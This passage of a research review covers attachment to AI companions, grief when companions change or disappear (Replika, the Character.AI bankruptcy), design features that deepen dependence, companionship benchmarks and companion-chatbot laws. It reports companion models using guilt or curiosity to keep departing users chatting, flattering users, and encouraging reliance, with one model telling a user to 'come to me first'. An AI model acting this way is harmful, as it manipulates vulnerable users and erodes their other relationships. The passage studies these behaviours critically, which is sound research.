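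Reddit posts cannot show how the excluded teenagers were doing a few months later. Some may have slept better and seen more of their friends, while others may have moved to an app with weaker safeguards. This matters for judging the ban, because a week of misery followed by recovery would be less harmful than lasting distress.

### How losing a companion differs from losing a character

After *Friends* ended, viewers could rewatch it and find the characters unchanged. An AI companion can keep its name, face and place on the user's phone while its personality changes, so the user has to decide whether the old companion still exists. Grief psychologists call a loss ambiguous when someone is neither fully present nor fully gone, as with a parent who has dementia. Replika users who called their companions "lobotomized" were describing something similar.

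Companies also control the timing more tightly than television producers do. When producers decide to end a series, they often make a final episode, and viewers usually know the date. An AI company can change a companion overnight because of a regulator, a lawsuit or a new product. Wu recounts that in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of a natural endpoint and vulnerability to product shutdowns as two separate risks. The combination seems particularly hard on users, because nothing in the relationship prepares them for an ending the company can impose at any time.

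A third difference is the personal history. Fans of a cancelled series can reminisce with other people who knew the character, but companion users may lose both the record of their own jokes, confessions and bad nights and the only other party that could refer to them. If stored history strengthens commitment, as the investment model predicts, it should also make the loss worse.

Copying a companion's records to another service may not preserve the companion. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines discussions on the Chinese social network RedNote around July 2026, when new national rules on humanlike AI took effect and several large providers restricted or withdrew user-created companions. People copied chat histories, character descriptions and voice recordings to other services, then tested whether the new version remembered them. Many found that it felt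 like somebody else. The paper paraphrases one person, who had talked to a companion for nearly three years, as saying that copying its memories and character did not make it the same companion.

Some users considered the companion the same if it could still use their shared past in conversation, and others if it spoke and behaved towards them in a familiar way. Some kept the original account open in case the company restored the companion, while talking to a copy elsewhere.

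People's beliefs about what a companion is also affect how they cope with losing it. Lai describes earlier research by Banks on the shutdown of Soulmate, another companion app. Users who thought of their companion as a portable personality tried to "reincarnate" it on a different service, while those who thought it belonged to the app mourned it as a death. Television viewers can't move a character to another service in this way.

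### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's users spent much of autumn 2026 in what Möri would call an uncertain breakup. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October, which allows it to keep operating while a Delaware court supervises the sale of its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the service was still running, paid subscriptions remained active, and they could export their data or delete their accounts. It also linked to support resources and warned that it would wind the platform down if no buyer offered to keep it going.

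Users had waited 51 days for an answer when, on 2 December, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, including its brand, apps and AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, as The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million.

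The buyer was a new company, and Character.AI had tried to keep secret who was backing it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that the judge forced the disclosure that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) listed the hearing for 3 and 4 December, but it has since moved to 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sale around 31 December. If the deal falls through, another bidder, Immersive Holdings, could take over the platform.

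State attorneys general asked the court two days after the bankruptcy began to address privacy and the protection of minors before allowing any sale of data, according to Law360's report on their first filing, *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. They say the data include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, reports that they want the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and the AI models trained on them, from the sale.

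The terms announced on 2 December meet some of these objections. The company said the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or the associated data. Adults would keep access to their accounts, characters and chat histories "without interruption". But Jones points out that deleting a child's conversations does not remove whatever a model has already learned from them, and Character.AI acknowledges it trains its models on users' conversations.

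If the court excluded those models, the buyer would have to run the same characters on different ones. Users would keep their histories, but their companions might behave differently, much as Replika's did in 2023. Protecting some users' privacy could therefore cause others to grieve. The states' request may still be justified, since children's confessions should not become a commercial asset just to preserve the way a chatbot talks for adults who like it. Even without a court order, the promise of uninterrupted access does not require the new owner to keep the characters as they are.

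### How long the grief lasts

De Freitas and colleagues report that Replika users' posts stayed more negative for nearly a month, but their data ended on 28 February, 25 days after the change. Except on one day, the share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level until the data ended. The community was therefore upset for at least that long, but the data don't show when its mood recovered. A longer record would have been harder to interpret, because on 24 March the company let existing users return to their original companions.

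The Chinese data covered a similar period, from the deadline of 15 July to 10 August. They were thinnest for the posts that matter most to this question, those from after the deadline period. Yuan and colleagues had sampled 34 of these, but 14 had disappeared by the time they collected the discussions. Wu's collection of #keep4o posts covers a much longer period, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. But the campaign was also responding to new events, including the final retirement in February, so its length does not necessarily show that users grieved for months.

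Posts are a poor measure of recovery because the group of people posting changes over time. Suppose 100 users post about their grief in the first week, and 70 of them feel better a month later and stop posting. The remaining 30 may sound as unhappy as the whole group did at first, even though most people have recovered. Posts could also understate the remaining grief if some people leave the community because reading about the loss is too painful.

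None of these studies measured the bond before the loss and then the same person's distress several times afterwards. Researchers could do this by surveying Character.AI's adult users before and after the new owner takes over, when some characters may change. They could also compare people who were just under 18 when the company imposed its ban with people who were just over. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so a lasting difference between them would be fairly good evidence of the effect of losing the chats.

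### Which breakup findings carry over

Researchers have found a link between bond strength and distress in every setting where they have looked for one, although the evidence from real losses of AI companions comes from what people chose to post. It is still reasonable to expect the grief to fade, since people usually recover from other losses, but nobody has shown how quickly it fades after the loss of an AI companion or for how many people it doesn't.

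| Possible predictor of distress | Losing a media figure | Losing an AI companion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong bond | More distress in all kinds of ending studied | More signs of distress among users who described an attachment partner | Transfers, though nobody measured the bond before a real loss |
| Attachment anxiety | More distress expected in an imagined loss | No direct evidence | Untested |
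| Loneliness | More distress after *Friends*; mixed results since | No direct evidence | Untested |
| Uncertainty about whether the loss is final | No clear effect | Some users keep trying to repair the companion | May matter more for AI |
| Being able to return to the old version | No close equivalent, since old episodes remain available | Less mourning in an imagined loss, but still a good deal | Promising; untested in a real loss |
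| Time since the loss | Small decline over two weeks | Posts still more negative after 25 days | Fading is likely, but its speed is unknown |

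## Which design features strengthen attachment and dependence

Researchers have tested a few of the features that companies can change in a companion, such as how warm it is or how much it remembers, in randomised experiments. The evidence on the other features is either correlational or inferred from what is known about how bonds form. Some experiments measured how close people felt to the companion, but others measured only how long they kept talking to it, which can increase without people becoming more attached.

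### A warm, human-like personality

A human-like personality should make a companion seem more real and make users feel understood. The evidence is strongest for this feature, and comes mainly from the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. The trial compared versions of an AI that were warm or cold to varying degrees.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. Kirk's team trained an additional list, called a steering vector, to capture the difference between replies that seek a relationship and replies that avoid one. They added it to one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to researchers:

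steered state = normal state + (λ × steering vector)

The researchers assigned about 400 people to each of five steering strengths (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). At zero, the model behaved normally. At positive strengths, it joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences, gradually revealed more about itself and showed an interest in the relationship. The researchers steered the model because users could have overridden a simpler written instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style, models following written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while a strongly steered model hardly changed.

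The table shows average differences on 100-point scales, both between the versions and between the topics that people were assigned to discuss.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold versions | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 | 5.7 |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | 7.5 |
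| Relying on the AI | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 | 6.7 |

Warmth had its largest effects on how people saw the AI, but emotional conversation increased their reliance on it more than warmth did. People who talked to warm versions were also 6.0 points sadder when the conversations ended.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because constant displays of emotion put people off. A limit on only the most effusive behaviour would therefore miss the versions that people bonded with most. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found them steadily more relationship-seeking over time. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, closer to the peak than to the extreme.

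After a month of conversations with the AI, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did, compared with roughly 28% of a separate group who had talked to it only once (about twice the odds). The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so something other than the month of conversations could explain part of the gap.

The steering vector changed many features together, so the trial can't show whether humour, claims of feeling or something else caused the effects. A smaller experiment tested some of these features separately. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), participants were better at taking the chatbot's perspective when it expressed more emotion, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Giving it a human identity had a smaller effect on perspective-taking, and also made participants feel more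 sympathy for it. That sympathy could make a chatbot harder to leave, though it is not the same as attachment.

Attachment may depend on where a companion appears in the user's life as well as on how it behaves. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an assistant that Borges built and added to group chats with friends, with a name, a picture and its own phone number. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photo of her baby. Borges and Gill argue that a phone number and a place among someone's contacts make software feel like a social being, whatever its abilities. Their evidence is Borges's own account and 12 interviews, so this is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested by experiment.

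Users would lose less from a colder companion than they might expect. Participants in Kirk's trial found warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and they came to like the cold ones more as the weeks passed. But 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% at any other level of warmth.

Making a companion less warm is riskier when someone already loves it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post from a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over more than a year. After an update made it more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, and left. A company could avoid much of this distress by making only new companions less warm.

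### Memory across conversations

Two large trials found little sign that memory deepens a user's bond with a companion over the first days and weeks, although memory would be expected to deepen it by giving them a shared history.

Half of Kirk's participants talked to a version of the AI that could draw on summaries of their earlier conversations. They noticed the feature, rating the AI's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without it. Yet memory had no effect on how likeable or engaging they found the AI, or on their mental health, and it moved them only 3.0 points towards seeing the AI as a friend. Participants also found warm versions without memory more personalised than cold ones, so a friendly manner may give some of the impression of being remembered.

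In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested memory more directly. On each of five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes getting advice about their relationships from a chatbot. The chatbot either remembered earlier sessions, knew the person from a long questionnaire, or knew nothing about them. Closeness grew in all three groups and ended up almost the same, averaging 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without any personal information.

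The trial cannot rule out that memory increases closeness gradually. Without memory, closeness grew by about 0.15 points per session. Memory added an estimated 0.03 points per session, with a standard error of 0.03, so the true figure could plausibly lie between −0.03 and 0.09. Memory could therefore have increased the rate of growth by more than half without producing a statistically significant result.

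Memory may also affect what people reveal before it affects how they feel. Disclosures rose faster with the chatbot that remembered, although participants did not report confiding more. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the result may be due to chance. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a similar effect in CareCall, a public health service that checks in on people by phone, where long-term memory made the system feel familiar and encouraged people to say more about their health.

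The investment model predicts that a companion that remembers three years of a user's life would be harder to leave, but none of this research tests such a companion. Removing memory would also inconvenience users, who would have to keep explaining who they are.

### Messages the companion sends first

Users have more contact with a companion that messages them first, and its messages may arrive just when they want company. These messages also remove a natural limit on use, because users no longer have to think of opening the app.

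Regular contact from a system may strengthen attachment, but this is an inference. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* reports that such contact helps users feel continuity between conversations. It also describes PITCH, which held planning conversations in the morning and reflective ones in the evening. Contact did not guarantee influence, since people accepted some of PITCH's suggestions, negotiated over others and resisted the rest.

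The loss would depend on the message. A check-in someone has asked for can support a routine or reach a person who finds it hard to ask for help, while a message saying the companion is lonely offers the user much less.

### Appeals when the user tries to leave

Some companions respond to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty or curious. These appeals increase the time users spend with the companion and make it seem to have something to lose.

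In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in long conversations. The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user of six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion, said goodbye and recorded the reply.

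In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced none in 200 attempts. These figures come from simulated new users, so the rate in long relationships could be higher or lower.

To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read similar farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

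| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

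The paper's headline figure of a 14-fold increase appears to be for messages in the most effective condition. The increase in time was about sixfold, or 82 seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promise to say one more thing, while anger prompted some people to argue. Enjoyment was not why participants stayed. The researchers read conversations from people who kept writing, and about three-quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. The promise of one more thing may be the most troubling tactic, because it held people longest without making them want to quit the app.

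Guilt did not explain any of the effects. This bears on the theory in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that a companion's simulated distress makes users want to care for it as well as be comforted by it. Leaving would then mean abandoning someone who seems to need them. The theory predicts that pleas to stay work better on people who are already attached. De Freitas and colleagues found no difference between people who had chatted for five minutes and those who had chatted for 15, but neither is long enough to form the kind of bond the theory describes.

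The experiments are strong evidence that these replies delay users who try to leave. They did not measure attachment, so any effect on dependence is inferred from longer sessions and interrupted attempts to leave. Users would lose almost nothing if apps removed these replies.

### Flattery and constant agreement

Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy". It may make people feel understood, and feeling understood is one of the better-supported reasons people feel close to a chatbot.

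When Kirk's team tested the steered model for sycophancy, its score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The warm versions in the trial were therefore probably more flattering, which may explain some of their effect. But flattery kept rising with the dose, while attachment was lower at 1 than at 0.5, so flattery alone cannot explain the results.

Akbulut and colleagues summarise experiments on relationships between people, in which flattering advice made participants less inclined to act generously in a conflict and longer exposure to it reduced their satisfaction with human company. This suggests a route to dependence, since someone who finds friends less satisfying has more reason to return to the chatbot. That link is an inference, because neither outcome is a measure of attachment to an AI.

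A companion that flattered less could still be kind. For example, it could acknowledge that a user is hurt without agreeing that a friend deserves to be cut off. Users would lose some easy reassurance, and a few might miss it badly.

### Voice and avatar

The experiments give little evidence that a voice or a face increases attraction or makes a companion seem more real. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the assigned voice made no significant difference to loneliness or dependence. In the experiment on empathy, a human identity and emotional language increased empathy for the chatbot, but non-verbal expressions did not. Borges and Gill describe earlier work in which such cues made a chatbot seem less human when used alone, but more human when combined with a name or conversational language.

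A companion's words may therefore matter more than its voice or face. This evidence comes from general chatbots or short experiments, so it may not apply to a voice someone has chosen for a romantic partner. Removing voice would also exclude people who find typing or reading difficult.

### Romantic and sexual modes

Romantic modes act on attraction and on fantasy, which was the best predictor of intensity among people with chatbot partners. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) closely examined 2,468 chatbot descriptions for *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, the Character.AI study that NYU Tandon summarised. Many of the intimate characters held power over the user or had violent storylines. Some users complained of too much sexual content and others of too little.

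The study is descriptive, so it does not show that these modes make people more attached. The grief after Replika removed erotic role-play doesn't show it either, because the people who used the feature may already have been attached when they started. Banning these modes would take away a private way to explore sexuality or enjoy romantic fiction.

### Paid intimacy

Payment could strengthen commitment by making users reluctant to waste the money they have invested. It also gives companies a reason to charge for greater intimacy in stages, once the user has begun to care.

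De Freitas and colleagues note that companies earn more from longer use through subscriptions, purchases and advertisements. Five of the six apps they studied sold premium features, and all five produced manipulative farewells. Flourish did neither and is also a public benefit corporation. But the rate of manipulative farewells varied widely among the five. PolyBuzz and Chai both carried advertisements, yet PolyBuzz's rate was more than four times Chai's, so the way an app makes money does not fully determine how it behaves. The effect of payment on attachment is still an inference. If companies could not charge for intimacy, some might raise the price of ordinary access or sell more advertising.

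### Unlimited availability

Constant access increases exposure to a companion and lets people reach it whenever they feel lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked or used it every night before bed.

The evidence is mostly correlational. Heavy users tend to do worse, and Hwang and colleagues found that engagement predicted attachment. Akbulut's participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, whereas Kirk's felt less understood as the weeks went on. Perhaps closeness rises during the first week and then fades, but the trials used different models and questions. Both also limited conversations to a set time, so neither tested access at any hour. People who are awake and frightened at night would lose the most if that access disappeared.

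### How to measure what a model does

To limit these behaviours, a company or regulator must be able to detect them without waiting to see which users become dependent. Two benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, take different approaches.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, wrote a test of single replies. They identified 31 kinds of companionship behaviour, mostly from 53 Reddit posts about bonds with chatbots, and had three language models write 368 messages that express them. In one, the user says that the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them. The model being tested answers once. Another model, Qwen-3, then rates the answer as low, medium or high on eight traits:

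- four that reinforce companionship, namely flattery, human-like claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people;
- four that maintain a boundary, namely pointing to other people, admitting professional limits, admitting the limits of a program, and declining a human role.

All four models tested reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in between. Claude was the most likely to decline a human role when users spoke of love or friendship. But when users described grief or loneliness, Claude set as few boundaries as Gemma-3 and fewer than o3-mini.

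Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users are most vulnerable, but o3-mini's results don't fit that pattern well. Their test also relied on one judge and one answer per message. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the test with three judges and took the majority rating.

Single replies also miss how a conversation develops. A model might decline to be someone's best friend in the first message and accept by the tenth. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 play a user who becomes steadily more involved over up to 12 turns. It took the part of a student, a writer, a lawyer or a recently widowed retiree, each starting with an ordinary request. The simulated user then escalated in one of three ways, in all three together, or not at all:

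- treating the model as if it had a mind or a body;
- expressing affection and looking for it in return;
- handing over decisions and replacing people with the model.

With eight models and five repeats of each combination, this produced 800 conversations. Judges scored every reply on seven signals, six of which count towards the results. Zero means that the model kept a boundary, 1 is neutral, 2 mildly reinforces the user's behaviour and 3 actively reinforces it. The overall score is the average of three parts:

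overall = (human-likeness + attachment + dependency) ÷ 3

The table shows the average scores from the main judge across all conversations.

| Model | Human-likeness | Attachment | Dependency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
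| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| An older fast Grok model | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Even the highest overall score is about neutral, because the averages include ordinary conversations and early turns. The models differed more when the user escalated in all three ways. Both Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash then finished above 1.5, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. One Grok model told a user to "come to me first" and said this was quicker than chasing opinions.

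Models from the same company scored similarly whatever their size, so Singh and colleagues suggest that training after the initial stage matters more than size. If so, companies can change this behaviour. The study covered the models available for free in April 2026, and its ranking applies only to that generation.

The main judge was the same version of Claude that played the user, and the Claude models came out best. A second judge, GPT-5.2, put the eight models in almost the same order, which makes favouritism an unlikely explanation for the ranking. But the size of the differences depended on the judge. The highest average was 7.1 times the lowest in Claude's scores and 2.4 times in GPT-5.2's. Claude gave 52% of replies a zero, while GPT-5.2 gave only 9% a zero. A pass mark based on one judge could therefore fail a model that would pass under the other.

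Neither benchmark followed real users. They can show that a model encourages someone to treat it as a partner, but not how many people will become dependent as a result.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Reminders that the user is talking to an AI are the best-known remedy for attachment, and some states already require them. In a February 2026 opinion article, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue against relying on these reminders. People in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to an AI and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. A reminder could encourage them to confide more, which might deepen the bond.

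Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could also hurt them. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". A reminder would repeat what already hurts that person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that a reminder could lead someone in crisis to think of dying as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the last message of one young person who died by suicide. This is a reason to time reminders very carefully, but it doesn't show that a reminder has caused a death.

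Their article is an argument, not an experiment, and some evidence points the other way. The AI's advantage in the experiments by Kleinert and colleagues depended on it being labelled human, so telling new users that they are talking to an AI may prevent some closeness. Reminding regular users every few hours probably adds little. Singh and colleagues also cite a mathematical model in which sustained flattery can lead even a perfectly rational person into false beliefs, despite warnings about the flattery.

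Kirk's trial indirectly tests time limits, because participants grew sadder about conversations ending even though each one was short. A short daily limit might not prevent attachment, but it could protect sleep and leave time for other people.

A break gives users a chance to stop, but the companion can undermine it. Jessie's chat window had a prominent button for ending the chat, and the manipulative replies still kept people in the conversation. Breaks would probably work better if the app imposed them without letting the companion comment. A rule that covered only replies to a goodbye would miss most conversations, since people usually leave without saying goodbye.

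A second model could check for signs of dependence that the companion does not address. Singh and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a model to flag parasocial cues in users' messages. *From Reliance to Overreliance* reports that dependence often appeared as people turning to the AI more and more for support and reassurance. This is difficult to detect because the model would need to track each person over time, which means keeping a sensitive record of their worst moments.

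False alarms are another problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are dependent, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. It would flag 45 dependent users and 95 others, so only about one flag in three would be right. A flag might justify having the companion respond more gently or having a person review the case, but it would hardly justify suddenly cutting off the user's access.

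Prompting users towards human contact has a sound purpose. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which texting daily with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. Akbulut's participants also became less comfortable asking people for advice after five days with the chatbot, except those whose chatbot had information about them from a questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this version felt more like a machine, which made it a poorer substitute for a person. Their trial had no group that went without AI, so the chatbot may not have caused the decline.

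INTIMA scores a model higher for suggesting that users turn to other people, but it does not measure whether they then do so. Suggesting a specific person the user has mentioned, such as a sister, is more likely to help than a standard line about reaching out, which could sound dismissive to someone who has nobody to call.

### The features ranked

The features are ranked by how strong the evidence is that each one deepens attachment or dependence. Voice and avatar come last, below payment, because experiments found that they have little effect, while the effect of payment is uncertain.

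| Feature | Predictor it acts on | Best evidence | What would be lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, human-like personality | Realism, feeling understood | Experiment: Kirk and colleagues found more attachment over four weeks, with a peak at moderate warmth | Some early enjoyment and a sense of being understood; little helpfulness |
| Emotional appeals at goodbye | Exposure, sympathy for the companion | Experiments: De Freitas and colleagues found longer use; the effect on dependence is inferred | Almost nothing for users |
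| Unlimited availability | Exposure, passing need for company | Correlation: heavy users do worse; closeness also grew over repeated sessions | Comfort at night or in a crisis |
| Flattery and agreement | Feeling understood | Correlation with warmth in a steered model; experiments on human relationships | Easy reassurance |
| Memory | Shared history, investment | Experiments: no effect on closeness over five days, and a small shift towards seeing the AI as a friend | Continuity; users would have to repeat themselves |
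| Romantic and sexual modes | Attraction, fantasy | Correlation: fantasy goes with intense bonds, and users grieved after a removal | Sexual exploration and romantic fiction |
| Messages sent first | Exposure | Inference from systems that check in regularly | Check-ins that some users want |
| Paid intimacy | Investment | Inference from companies' incentives | Revenue that may keep basic access cheap |
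| Voice and avatar | Attraction, realism | Experiments: no significant effect of voice on dependence, or of non-verbal expression on empathy | Access for people who find text difficult |

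## Which features laws already target

Every US state law on companion chatbots requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but most people in relationships with chatbots already know this. Fewer laws restrict warm, human-like personalities or appeals to stay, even though the experimental evidence is strongest for these features, and most of the laws that do restrict them cover only minors.

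### The main laws

Twelve US states had passed companion bot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

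New York added a second, much stricter law on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bill S9051B, restricts twelve kinds of feature from 1 January 2027. It covers any generative AI that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", except some business and single-purpose tools, so it can apply to ChatGPT as well as Replika.

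In May 2026, the European Union had no specific legal framework for AI companions (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026). On 17 September, the European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which is not yet law. Article 14 of the proposal covers both AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. China's Interim Measures, described in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that simulate a human personality and sustain emotional interaction, whatever the user's age.

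| Feature | Main rules | Who they protect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and reminders | All 12 state laws; China's Measures | Everyone, with stricter duties for minors in some states |
| Crisis protocols | All 12 state laws; China's Measures | Everyone |
| Simulated emotion and relationships | S9051B; KIDS Act proposal | Minors |
| Inducing emotional dependence | China's Measures | Everyone |
| Memory of past conversations | S9051B; KIDS Act proposal | Minors |
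| Engagement techniques | Ten of the 12 state laws; S9051B | Minors |
| Obstructing a user who wants to leave | China's Measures | Everyone |
| Sexual content and romance | Most of the 12 state laws; S9051B; China's Measures | Minors |

### Disclosure and reminders

Some of the 12 state laws require disclosure only at the start of a conversation, while others require repeated notices in long ones. Washington also requires companies to stop a chatbot from telling any user that it is human. Several other states require this only for minors.

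China requires more frequent reminders. Yang (2026), in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, reports that providers must send a reminder to anyone who has used the service continuously for more than two hours. They must also label AI-generated content and show a noticeable alert to users with signs of excessive dependence.

The evidence for an initial disclosure is stronger than the evidence for repeated ones. Experiments by Kleinert and colleagues suggest that honestly labeling an AI may prevent some closeness at the start, but the argument for reminding established users is based on inference.

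The two-hour threshold has a different weakness, which is that it can miss heavy use split into short sessions. Someone who talks to a companion for five hours a day in six 50-minute sessions may never see the reminder, even though it will appear for someone who spends one long evening a month writing a story with a companion.

### Crisis protocols

All 12 state laws require companies to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write and refer those users to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require companies to escalate cases when the signs are severe or recur. Some states' protocols also cover eating disorders or violence towards others.

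The case for these rules rests on the seriousness of the harm and the small burden of a referral, not on attachment. The laws give companies little guidance on how to respond well. Tobey and colleagues found only two that mention clinical practice or evidence. Oregon requires clinical best practice when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, and Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring such thoughts.

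A protocol can also work at the start of a conversation and fail later. The Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, includes a finding that long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards. A company that tests only its chatbot's first reply could therefore miss the failures most likely to affect attached users, who tend to have longer conversations.

### Simulated emotion and relationships

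S9051B goes furthest here. For minors, it bans outputs that:

- suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or has feelings;
- state or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- present personal opinions or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote.

The KIDS Act proposal is more general. It would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). China's rule, which also protects adults, prohibits services that "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction" (translation quoted in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*). China also bans virtual companions and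 romantic partners for minors (CGTN, 2026).

The evidence is strongest for a human-like personality, so lawmakers have good reason to target it. But Kirk and colleagues changed many traits at once, so their trial supports limiting the whole style more than banning each trait separately. The evidence on flattery is mostly correlational, and none of the trials tested whether a chatbot's opinions make people attached to it.

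The evidence also comes from a different group than the one these laws protect. The New York State Senate said in its announcement of the bill that the sponsor had drawn on "the most current research" about young users, but every participant in Kirk's trial was an adult. Minors may well be more susceptible. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) considers this plausible but calls the evidence on minors limited, and it found documented emotional harm in both age groups. New York is applying adult findings to teenagers, which is plausible, but its bill doesn't protect adults, to whom the findings apply directly.

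Roeingh points out that Article 14 does not mention how companies train their models, although training may produce much of this behaviour. That gap may matter less than it seems, because companies will have to change a chatbot's training to comply if regulators enforce limits on what it does.

Connecticut's law prohibits companies from offering an AI companion to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the companion is "capable of" certain harmful interactions. A determined user can get most language models to say almost anything, so the law, read literally, could come close to banning companions for minors.

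### Engagement techniques

Ten of the 12 state laws add protections for minors. These protections generally require reasonable measures against designs that maximise engagement, such as points and rewards, and against emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking adults for help. S9051B also bans outputs that encourage keeping conversations secret or that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails.

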